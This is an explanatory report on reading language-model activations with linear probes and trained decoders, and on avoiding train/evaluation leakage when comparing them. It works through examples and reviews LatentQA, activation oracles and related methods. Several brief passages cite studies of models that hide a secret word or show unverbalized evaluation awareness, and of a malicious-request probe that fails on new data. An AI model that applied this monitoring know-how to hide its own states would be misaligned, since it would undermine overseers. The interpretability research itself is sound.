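# Trained decoders and linear probes on language-model activations: comparing them without train/evaluation leakage

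## What are linear probes, trained decoders and data leakage?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers before it writes any output, and those numbers can carry information that doesn't appear in the output. Researchers use a separate model to read them. The simplest kind is the linear probe, a small classifier that answers one fixed question, such as whether a review is favourable. A more recent kind is the trained decoder, usually a language model, which takes the same numbers and answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. Researchers can test both on the same question and compare the scores, but the comparison is fair only if neither model has had access to the test answers. This is hard to establish for the decoder because it has already been trained on other data.

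In this report, "target model" means the language model under study, and "readout" means any probe or decoder used to read it.

### Activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens' vectors, and then an MLP layer, a small neural network, processes each vector separately. Both layers add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so at any depth a token's vector is its original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, which is called the residual stream. Each token's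 vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer and one token position. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, index each activation by token and layer, and treat all the activations of a layer as a table with one row per token and one column per dimension.

These tables get so large that a researcher has to choose which activations to read. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers and 8,192 entries per activation. In such a model, a fifty-token prompt yields 4,000 activations, or about 33 million numbers. Jalal-Kamali wanted to predict, before the model responded, whether it would answer a request or ask a clarifying question. Given 100 requests that conflicted mildly with its trained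 values, the model answered 58 and asked a clarifying question in response to the other 42. In a model of this type, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token of the prompt is the only position where they can reflect the whole prompt and none of the response. Jalal-Kamali recorded the residual stream there, at every fourth layer.

### The linear probe

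Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name. They worked with image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The probe has trainable weights, but fitting it never changes the model under measurement. For a yes/no question the probe is a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

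Here h is the activation, w contains one weight for each entry of h, and b is a single number called the bias. The product w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid converts w·h + b into a probability p, and p above 0.5 counts as a "yes".

To illustrate the fitting, suppose activations have only two entries and four film reviews produce the activations below. The first entry tracks whether the review is favourable, and the second varies for unrelated reasons.

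| Review | Activation h | Favourable? | p at the start | p after one step | p after two steps | p with w = (3, 0), b = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| B | (2, −1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| D | (0, −1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Training starts with all weights and the bias at zero, so every p is 0.5. To update a weight, each step multiplies each review's error (label minus p) by the review's entry for that weight, averages the products over the four reviews, and adds the result to the weight. It also adds the average error to the bias. In the first step the errors are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The first weight rises by (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2) / 4 = 0.5, the contributions to the second weight cancel, and the bias stays at zero. In the second step the errors are 0.27, 0.27, −0.5 and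 −0.5, which raises the first weight to 0.77 and lowers the bias to −0.12. After this step, p is on the correct side of 0.5 for all four reviews.

With labels this cleanly separated, further steps would enlarge the weights forever, since larger weights push p closer to 0 and 1. Practitioners therefore add a penalty on the squared size of the weights (an L2 penalty), which keeps them finite. The last column uses round numbers for such weights. With these, a new review with activation (1.4, −0.5) would get 3 × 1.4 − 3 = 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is 0.77, a fairly confident "favourable". As Alain and Bengio note, the fitting problem is convex, so the procedure can't get stuck in a false optimum, and the data and the penalty determine the probe.

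### Held-out data, folds and scores

A perfect fit on four reviews proves little, and it proves even less as the number of weights grows. Jalal-Kamali points out that a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 training examples will fit those examples perfectly whether or not the activations hold any signal. The probe therefore has to be scored on examples that were not used to fit it.

Researchers usually split their data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as the penalty strength or the layer to read, and compute the final score on the test set. *Cross-validation*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, explains why two sets are not enough: a researcher who keeps adjusting the settings until the test score looks good leaks information about the test set into the model, even though the model was never trained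 on test examples.

Splitting a small dataset three ways leaves few examples for training. K-fold cross-validation makes better use of the data. The researcher divides the examples into K parts, called folds, fits a model on all folds but one, and scores it on the fold left out. This is repeated until each fold has served once as the test, and the researcher reports the average score. With 100 prompts and five folds, the researcher fits five separate probes, each on 80 prompts, and scores each on the remaining 20. Any preparation that learns from data, such as rescaling each entry to a common range, must also be fitted on the training folds alone. Where examples come in related groups, such as several samples from one patient or several rewordings of one prompt, each group must stay whole on one side of the split so that the probe isn't tested on examples related to those it was trained on.

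Jalal-Kamali's probe followed this scheme, with a further round of cross-validation inside each training portion to set the penalty. The study also shuffled the labels 200 times per layer and reran the whole procedure each time to measure how well the probe would score by chance. From layer 16 onward, the probe scored higher with the real labels than in any shuffled run.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95 of 100 reviews are unfavourable, a readout that always answers "unfavourable" is 95% accurate. Balanced accuracy, which Jalal-Kamali used, averages the accuracy on each class, so chance is 0.5.

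AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. Suppose a probe gives two favourable reviews 0.80 and 0.45, and two unfavourable ones 0.40 and 0.10. Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 is 75%, because the second favourable review scores below the cut-off. AUROC is 1.0, because both favourable reviews score higher than both unfavourable ones. When a probe and a decoder use different cut-offs, which one appears better can therefore depend on the measure.

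Scores also vary with the dataset. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well ten probes could predict from a model's activations whether it would emit a particular marker, using four benchmarks. The strongest probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 at the best position, just before the model began its reasoning. Another probe reached 0.931 on one benchmark but scored below chance on a second.

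### Leakage

Leakage is any route by which information about the evaluation items or their labels influences the readout or the choices made in building it. If a teacher assigns the questions from Friday's algebra exam as homework, the students will get excellent marks, but the teacher will learn little about who can do algebra. Leakage can happen by accident, and it can't be detected from the scores alone.

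Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the label that arises from data collection, sampling or pre-processing. Because this relationship will be missing from new data, the measured score is usually too high. They sort the causes into three families: poor separation of training and test data, inputs that give away the answer, and test data that differ from the cases the scientific claim is about. The last family includes splits that put related examples in both the training and test data.

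Data leakage is common. By May 2024, an online list from the same project, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had collected 41 papers that report such errors in 30 fields, affecting 648 studies. One of its cases closely resembles the comparison between decoders and probes. Several studies of civil war prediction had claimed that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old method. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantively better. Finding the errors required the code and data, because reading the papers would not have exposed them.

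### The trained decoder, and what an experiment cannot see of it

To build a probe, researchers choose a question, label examples and fit the weights, and they repeat this for each new question. They train a decoder only once, on other data, and users then apply it unchanged to new activations and new questions. *LatentQA* introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, which is now also called LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders meant to answer arbitrary questions of this kind. They used about a million examples: questions about a model's hidden instructions, seven existing classification datasets recast as yes/no questions, and exercises in predicting the text around an activation. Anthropic, where several of these researchers work, hopes that such oracles can serve as probes "on demand", since the user only has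 to write the question.

This convenience makes leakage harder to check for a decoder than for a probe. In a five-fold test on 100 prompts, anyone can list the 80 prompts used to train each probe and compare them with the 20 used to test it. The decoder is trained outside the experiment, on a million or so examples, and it builds on a language model whose own training text outsiders can seldom inspect. Dividing the evaluation data into folds doesn't remove any overlap with this earlier training data, because nobody refits the decoder between folds.

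The film reviews above show how easily training and evaluation data can overlap. Activation oracles are trained on questions that include whether a text expresses positive sentiment, and some of the texts are film reviews. Anyone comparing an oracle with a newly fitted probe on a public collection of reviews would first need to know whether the oracle had already been trained on those reviews and their labels.

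### Three claims that a high score might support

Even without leakage, a high score may be interpreted as any of three claims about the target model, each of which requires different evidence.

The weakest claim is that some readout can recover the label from the activations. How much this means depends on how powerful the readout is. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump holds at least as much information as the photograph, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. A reader with enough computing power and patience could also find the lion in the dump, but would have to do most of the processing needed to recognize it.

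A stronger claim is that the target model represents the label in a simple form that a weighted sum can find. Linear probes suit this claim because they can do little computation of their own. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a high score from a larger probe may mean that the probe has learned the task itself. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a check devised by Hewitt and Liang, which trains the probe on random labels that it can get right only by memorising, then subtracts that score from its score on the real labels. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones. A decoder with many layers of its own can do even more computation, so its success does not by itself show that the target model holds the answer in a simple form.

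Even a linear probe may detect something other than the intended label. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for malicious requests scored 99.6% on data like its training set but 29.5% on malicious requests from another collection, which suggests that it had learned surface patterns of the first dataset. Jalal-Kamali tested for a similar problem by fitting the same kind of probe to a much smaller model that had not produced the responses. The smaller model's probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.87 for the 70-billion-parameter model's probe. Much of what the larger model's probe detected was probably the ambiguity of the prompts, which any competent model would represent.

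The hardest claim to establish is that the target model uses the label when it produces its output. No readout score can establish this, because the readout is trained separately from the target model and the score measures only the readout. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examined models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. In some conditions, a logistic-regression probe identified the hidden concept almost perfectly while the model's output layer did not rank the word highly. Belinkov describes a more direct test by Elazar and colleagues, who removed a property from a model's activations by repeatedly fitting linear probes and deleting the directions they found. The model's performance on its original task did not always fall much, even for properties that probes had read easily.

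Interventions like these are needed to show that a model uses a direction, and Jalal-Kamali's indicated that it did. Adding the direction that separated the two kinds of response to the residual stream raised the rate of clarifying questions from 40% to 86% on 50 test prompts, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Deleting the direction reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9, while deleting a random direction reduced it only to 19. The model evidently relied on that direction for most of the behaviour, though something else produced the nine remaining cases.

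## How is a trained decoder built, and what data does it see?

Unlike a linear probe, a trained decoder usually starts as a copy of the target model, so it can already read, write and recall facts. It still has to learn to accept activations as input, and the main decoders differ in how they learn this and from what data.

### Patching activations into an unmodified model

Two forerunners of trained decoders, Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) and SelfIE (Chen et al., 2024), involved no training. Both methods run the target model on a text, copy an activation, and paste it into a second run of the same model in place of a token's vector, a step known as patching. For example, a Patchscopes user can take an activation from the phrase "the World Cup winner Italy", patch it over the X in the prompt "The official currency of X", and let the model finish the sentence. If the patch works,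 the model continues with the euro.

Feeding a middle-layer activation into the first layers of a second language model often doesn't work without further training, because those layers normally receive token embeddings, which look quite different. Training the second model to handle such input helps a great deal. On six kinds of factual question in *LatentQA*, a trained decoder averaged about 70% accuracy, while Patchscopes, which involves no such training, averaged about 32%.

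### LatentQA: training on questions about hidden instructions

Training a decoder requires descriptions of what activations mean, and nobody can write these by looking at 4,096 numbers. *LatentQA* instead gives the target model an instruction and treats that instruction as the description of what the model's activations should contain.

Each example consists of a control, a stimulus, a completion, and a question with its answer. The control is an instruction, such as "Imagine you are a pirate." The stimulus is an ordinary user message, such as "What color is the sky?" The completion is a reply that follows the instruction, such as "It be blue, matey." The question might be how the assistant will speak, and the answer "Like a pirate." Without the control, most stimuli would produce a reply in the model's default style, leaving little to ask about.

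OpenAI's o1-preview, a language model released in 2024, wrote most of this material. The team drafted some controls by hand, then had o1-preview generate thousands more, expand each into a short dialogue, and write questions and answers about it. Some questions ask for a description of the control, and others ask about its implications, such as how a model told to promote humour would respond to a stressed user. The stimulus must not reveal the control. For a control that asks for a paradox, the instructions to o1-preview list a user mentioning a fascination with brain teasers as an unacceptable stimulus, and a user asking for an interesting thought as an acceptable one. The dataset has 16,732 data points: 4,670 about goals, 3,359 about personas, and 8,703 with questions about information supplied in the control, such as a story.

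A decoder could do well on such data without learning anything useful. The residual stream at the word "pirate" still contains the embedding of "pirate", so a decoder that received the control's activations could copy the answer. The team therefore used three formats, in which the decoder receives the activations of the control alone, the stimulus alone, or the stimulus and completion together. The last two mask the control, so the target model still reads it but the decoder doesn't receive its activations. Attention layers carry traces of the control to later tokens, and with the stimulus alone, the decoder has to infer the pirate from the activations of "What color is the sky?" Masking is less effective when the completion is included, because the decoder can infer the pirate from "matey" alone.

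A training step then runs as follows:

1. The target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the main experiments, processes the text, and the researchers record its layer-15 activations. A typical input is about 50 tokens, each with a vector of 4,096 entries.
2. The decoder, a copy of the same model, receives one dummy token per activation, followed by the question. At layer 0, at the very start of the decoder, the recorded activations replace the dummy tokens' vectors.
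3. An update to the decoder makes the correct answer more probable.

The quantity to minimise in the last step is the usual loss for language models:

loss = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | A, q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where A stands for the activations, q for the question and aₜ for the t-th token of the answer. The update leaves the copied weights alone and changes only a set of small matrices added to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.

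The team trained a decoder for each of 25 combinations of five layers to read from and five to write to, and chose to read from layer 15 and write to layer 0. Middle layers probably hold the richest information about meaning, and writing to layer 0 gives the decoder the most layers to process it. Writing to layer 7 was almost as good, with a loss of 1.017 against 1.013. The team measured these losses on 500 separate controls, with duplicates of the training controls removed. It also used these 500 controls to show that loss falls with more data and larger models. Because the same controls were used to choose the layers, they were a validation set for that result, not an untouched test set.

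The labels describe the instruction, and nobody checked whether the target model's internal state matched it. Masking can't fix this. For many examples, o1-preview also wrote the completion, so the target model may never have behaved as labeled. The team acknowledges that activations have no ground truth and that the decoder may therefore hallucinate.

### Activation oracles: a wider mixture

Karvonen and colleagues kept this basic design and widened the training data. The prompt to an activation oracle contains the layer number, an ordinary question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and a question. For example, the prompt for three activations from layer 18 is "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

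After the oracle's second transformer layer, the following formula adds each activation to the vector at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's own vector, v is the target model's activation, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes the added vector as long as h. If h = (3, 4), its length is 5. If v = (0, 20), its direction is (0, 1), so h′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). An activation of (0, 2000) would give the same result. This norm-matching lets the oracle accept activations from any layer without recalibration, but it discards the length of v, which a linear probe fitted on raw activations can still use.

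*LatentQA* overwrote the placeholder's vector. Karvonen and colleagues switched to addition after overwriting at the second layer made activation norms grow 100,000-fold during training. They moved the injection to that layer from the start of the model mainly because Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 1–11% lower with injection at the start. The choice of layer made no difference to training loss for the two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT. The team also built an oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, using a somewhat different injection method and training all the model's weights.

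The million training examples, about 65 million tokens in all, divide as follows.

The **system-prompt questions** (64,000 examples) come from the *LatentQA* dataset. Half keep the original format, with activations from every token of the chosen segment. The other half supply only one to three neighbouring activations, so that the oracle also learns to answer questions with little input.

**Classification (336,000 examples).** The yes/no questions draw on 48,000 examples from each of seven datasets:

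- Geometry of Truth: whether a statement is true
- Relations: whether a stated fact about a subject is correct
- SST-2: whether a film review is favourable
- MD Gender: the gender of the person in a text
- SNLI: whether one sentence is consistent with another
- NER: whether a text mentions a particular name
- an English tense dataset: whether a sentence is in a given tense

The answers come from the datasets' own labels. For most datasets, half the questions ask about a wrong label, so the answer is "no". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 20 phrasings of each question. Two-thirds of the examples supply a single activation from near the end of the text. An oracle given the activations of a whole text can solve many of these tasks by text inversion, where it recovers the words from the activations and then classifies them.

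**Context prediction** supplies 600,000 training examples. In each, the oracle receives one or more activations from a passage and has to predict the tokens just before or just after them. Half the passages come from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Karvonen and colleagues give the length of both input and prediction as 1 to 20 tokens in their main text but 1 to 50 in their appendix. The passage itself supplies the answer, so more examples can be made from any text without labelling. The task also directly trains the oracle to reconstruct text from activations, the first half of text inversion.

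Both the variety and the quantity of training data seem to matter. On Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues compared two mixtures of 400,000 examples, one with only system-prompt and classification questions and the other with 60% context prediction. The more varied mixture scored higher on most measures, and the full set of a million examples scored higher still.

All the training activations come from the original target model. Many of the tests use activations from versions of that model fine-tuned to hold a secret or a new set of facts, and the oracle receives no further training before these tests.

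### What changed in the 2026 recipe

Activation oracles often invent details or give answers too vague to be wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) traces part of the problem to the training data. On AObench, the paper's own set of tests, oracles trained with the original recipe scored 0.244 and those trained with the full new recipe scored 0.435, after adjusting for chance.

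Replacing the *LatentQA* questions gave the largest gain, raising the score to 0.310 with everything else unchanged. Many of those questions ask about details of a long prompt that the decoder may not be able to recover from the activations it receives. Training a decoder to answer such questions teaches it to guess. For the new dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer) in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Sonnet had to judge what was plausible, because there is no ground truth for what can be recovered from the activations.

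For context prediction, Bauer and colleagues replaced FineWeb with on-policy text, which the target model had generated itself. Predicting how a web page continues requires knowledge of web pages, but to predict how the target will continue, a decoder may need information about what the target is computing. This reasoning is plausible, but the gain was small, from 0.244 to 0.274. They describe the original corpus as pretraining text only, but according to the original appendix, half of it is chat. Those chats date from 2023, before Qwen3-8B existed, so they weren't on-policy for that model either.

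The other two changes affect how activations reach the oracle. The original recipe took each example's activations from one layer, at 25%, 50% or 75% of the model's depth. The new recipe supplies activations from layers 21 to 25 together, because performance in a layer sweep peaked at layer 22, about 60% of the way through the model. It also doubles the injection strength, which barely changed the overall score but raised the score for avoiding hallucination from 79% to 85%.

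Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal and the gains in usability as substantial. Language models grade the open-ended answers on AObench, and the researchers found the grades noisy. The new recipe also changes what an evaluator has to check, because a large share of its training text is now the target model's reasoning, much of it about mathematics.

### Natural language autoencoders: learning without questions

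*LatentQA* and activation oracles both need questions with known answers, or at least text to predict. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used the activation itself as the training signal. Their system has two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a written description, and the reconstructor, which sees only the description, tries to turn it back into the activation. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

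L = E ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

where AV is the verbaliser, AR the reconstructor, and E the average over activations and sampled descriptions.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because its output consists of separate words and the error doesn't change smoothly with them. In the versions for open-weight models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of one activation, each description gets a score based on the reconstructor's error, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Both models train at the same time.

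Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

This objective does not require readable descriptions. When the researchers started both models as plain copies of the target, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. They therefore warm-start both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and lists the features a language model would use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries.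 This warm start alone brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a KL-divergence penalty for departing from a reference model helps keep the text readable.

The method is therefore unsupervised only after the warm start. Opus was given no activations, so its summaries are guesses, based on the text, about what a model might be computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries are written as short paragraphs under topic headings, and this style persists to the end of training. For the Claude models, about 95% of the texts resemble pretraining data and the rest are transcripts of earlier Claude models.

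An autoencoder of this kind describes an activation but doesn't answer questions about it. Comparing it with a probe requires either reading a yes or no from the description or training the verbaliser further on questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the verbaliser further on the *LatentQA* data. The resulting verbaliser outperformed a copy of the target model trained on those questions alone, but oracles first trained to predict the preceding text were often just as good.

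### Predictive concept decoders: a narrow channel

All these decoders give an answer without showing which part of the activation it came from. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made the path easier to inspect by placing a narrow channel between the target model and the decoder. An encoder first converts each activation a into a short list of active concepts:

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

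The matrix W_enc scores the activation against 32,768 learned directions, called concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb converts the result back into a vector that the decoder can accept. The encoder can't select concepts to fit the answer because it doesn't receive the question. The decoder gets information about the target only through those 16 concepts per token, since the original activation isn't part of its input.

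In the first of two training stages, Huang and colleagues cut passages from FineWeb into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads the first two pieces. The encoder compresses the activations of the middle piece, and the decoder predicts the last piece from the compressed activations. The encoder and decoder learn together, on 72 million tokens in the version used for the main tests. In a run of that length, nearly a third of the concepts stopped being active for any token, so the team added a term to the loss that revives unused concepts.

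In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to answer questions from SynthSys, a set of dialogues in which the target model has made an assumption about the user, such as their job or marital status. SynthSys includes a dialogue only if the target's answers to several questions are consistent with that assumption, so its labels are tied to the target's behaviour, unlike those in *LatentQA*. Huang and colleagues trained on 78 of the 80 user attributes and held out gender and age for testing. In one test example, a hidden system message implied that the user was male, and the decoder received only activations from a question about hormonal imbalances. The relevant active concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Researchers can inspect such concepts individually, which they can't do with an ordinary oracle.

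### What each decoder has already seen

Every trained decoder also starts with what its base model learned from its own training text. The *LatentQA* decoder could name currencies and athletes' sports although its training data contained no such questions. *LatentQA* attributes this to the decoder's existing knowledge as a language model. The models that wrote the training questions also shaped what the decoder learned. The table lists these sources for each decoder.

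| Decoder | Trained parts | Texts | Labels | Base model, with its prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes and SelfIE | None | None | None | The unmodified target model |
| *LatentQA* decoder | LoRA matrices on a copy of the target | 16,732 data points, mostly written by o1-preview | o1-preview's answers about the control | Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the main experiments |
| Activation oracle of Karvonen and colleagues | LoRA matrices on a copy of the target; all weights for Claude Haiku 3.5 | *LatentQA* dialogues, seven classification datasets, FineWeb, LMSYS-Chat-1M | o1-preview's answers, the datasets' own labels, neighbouring tokens | Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct or Claude Haiku 3.5 |
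| Activation oracle of Bauer and colleagues | LoRA matrices on a copy of the target | The target's own chains of thought, plus the earlier classification tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6's questions and answers, neighbouring tokens, the classification labels | Qwen3-8B |
| Natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Verbaliser and reconstructor | For Claude models, about 95% pretraining-like text and the rest older Claude transcripts | Claude Opus 4.5's summaries, then the activation itself | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 or Opus 4.6; open models such as Gemma-3-27B |
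| Predictive concept decoder of Huang and colleagues | Concept encoder, and LoRA matrices on a copy of the target | FineWeb, then SynthSys dialogues | Following tokens, then the target's assumption about the user | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |

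## Why can a trained decoder score higher than a linear probe on the same activations?

Even without leakage, a decoder can score higher than a linear probe for four reasons. It can compute things that a weighted sum can't, it usually receives more activations, it was trained on many more labelled examples, and it has stored facts about the world. Most published decoders have all four advantages, so you can't tell from a score difference alone which of them caused it.

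### Labels that no weighted sum can find

Suppose activations have two entries and fall into four equal, tight clusters at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first entry is 1 when a film review uses warm words and −1 when it uses harsh ones. The second is 1 when the reviewer is sincere and −1 when sarcastic. A review is favourable when the two entries have the same sign, so the label is their product. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") problem, a standard example of a nonlinear pattern.

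A linear probe can separate activations only with a straight boundary. The line x₁ + x₂ = 1 separates (1, 1) from the other three clusters, so it classifies every cluster correctly except the harsh, sarcastic reviews at (−1, −1). No line classifies all four correctly. The probe's score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, would have to be positive at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those two scores add up to 2b, so b would have to be positive. But the score would also have to be negative at both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where the two scores again add up to 2b, so b would have to be negative.

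Logistic regression doesn't reach even the 75% solution. When training starts from zero weights, the errors of the four clusters cancel, so every predicted probability stays at 0.5. Because the fitting problem is convex, no other weights give a lower loss. AUROC is 0.5 for any choice of weights. A weighted sum gives the two favourable clusters opposite scores and does the same for the two unfavourable ones, so a favourable review outranks an unfavourable one half the time.

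A network with two hidden units solves the problem. Each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero:

u₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), u₂ = max(0, −x₁ − x₂), output = u₁ + u₂ − 1

| Cluster | Favourable? | u₁ | u₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | yes | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | no | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | no | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A transformer decoder can compute a label that depends on the product x₁x₂ because its MLP layers contain thousands of nonlinear units. The activations already contain the information needed to predict the label, but a linear probe can't multiply x₁ by x₂. The probe would also succeed if the researcher added the product to its input.

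How much a nonlinear decoder gains over a linear probe depends on the label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model, for grammatical properties. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), a linear probe was 97.2% accurate and a probe with one hidden layer was 97.3% accurate. The gap was wider for predicting which word each word depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, the closest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, was 89.0% accurate, compared with 92.3% for a probe with one hidden layer and 93.9% for a probe with two.

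Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found a much larger gap, though against a weaker baseline. One task was to name a word's first letter. When Nadaf applied the output layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT directly to its intermediate activations, a method known as the logit lens, the correct letter was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for at most 8% of examples. A nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units scored 91% on words it hadn't been trained on. The logit lens isn't fitted to the task, so some of the gain may come from fitting a probe to the task rather than from the probe's nonlinearity.

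### More activations to read

A linear probe takes one vector as input. To apply it to a whole text, researchers usually use the last token's activation or average the activations of all tokens (mean pooling). The decoder in *LatentQA* receives the activation of every token in a segment. For a 50-token segment with 4,096 entries per activation, the decoder receives 204,800 numbers, compared with 4,096 for the probe. The activation oracle of Bauer and colleagues also takes activations from five layers at once.

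Averaging activations across tokens can hide a signal that appears at only one token. Suppose a linear probe's weighted sum w·h is 2 at one token of a ten-token text and 0 at the other nine. The average is 0.2, which a little noise can obscure. Using only the last token's activation avoids this dilution but misses the signal if it appears at another token.

Attention probes are a middle case between a linear probe and a decoder. In the version proposed by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the probe learns which tokens to read. For each token t, it computes a relevance score q·hₜ + c·t, where q is a learned vector of weights and c is a learned preference for earlier or later positions. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights aₜ that add up to 1:

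aₜ = exp(q·hₜ + c·t) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ + c·s)

output = Σₜ aₜ (v·hₜ)

Here v is a second learned vector, which is used to predict the label from each token as in a linear probe. In the ten-token example, if q·h is 4 at the informative token and 0 elsewhere, and c is 0, the informative token gets a weight of about 0.86, so the output is 0.86 × 2 = 1.72 instead of 0.2. Setting q and c to zero gives a mean probe, and making c very large gives a last-token probe.

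An attention probe can have several such units, called heads, whose outputs it adds together. With 4,096-entry activations and a yes/no question, eight heads need 65,544 weights, which is 16 times as many as a linear probe needs but far fewer than the billions in a decoder. A researcher can train these weights from scratch on the task's own training data.

In tests on two small Gemma models, EleutherAI found that eight-head attention probes mostly beat mean probes on one collection of datasets, while single-head probes had mixed results. On a second collection, even eight-head probes weren't clearly better than a last-token probe, although an attention probe can reproduce a last-token probe exactly. Extra flexibility helps only if there is enough training data to find good weights. Still, if the decoder receives every token and the probe receives only an average, the comparison partly measures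 the effect of averaging.

### More labels to learn from

A trained decoder can score higher because it has already learned from thousands or millions of other examples how activations tend to encode properties of text. A linear probe is trained only on the task's labeled examples, which are often too few to identify a direction that works on new prompts.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) describes this advantage mathematically. It measures how much a representation helps a Bayesian agent with given prior beliefs and a given amount of training data. More examples can add information because the agent is still learning the probabilities, which classical information theory treats as known. A representation can also make predictions worse: with very few labelled words, probes on the high-dimensional vectors of BERT, an early language model,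 overfitted so badly that they predicted less well than a simple categorical distribution. The framework's probes start with no beliefs about how representations relate to labels, so the measured information is zero before training, whereas a trained decoder can start well above zero on a new task.

Nadaf found that powerful probes without this head start often fit their training data but fail on new inputs. Nadaf trained a nonlinear probe for each of 1,272 combinations of model, task and layer. Each task had only 60 to 95 inputs, mostly single words, and a fifth of them were held out completely, so no test input appeared in training in any phrasing. Of the probes, 591 fitted their training data well, with the correct answer in the top ten for at least 95% of examples. On the held-out inputs, 165 of these had the correct answer in the top ten at least half the time, and the other 426 (72%)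 did so less than a tenth of the time.

The design of the tasks may account for part of this collapse. The probes had to choose among all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and in a task such as naming a country's capital, few held-out answers would have appeared as training labels. A newly fitted probe has no examples to learn from for the missing answers, whereas a pretrained decoder can already produce them. Either way, the result suggests that computing power alone doesn't explain why decoders do well. A decoder fitted from scratch to the same 50 to 75 inputs would have many more weights than a probe and could use them to memorise the inputs. The pretrained decoder's advantage depends on its earlier training, and leakage can also occur during that training.

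### Facts the decoder already knows

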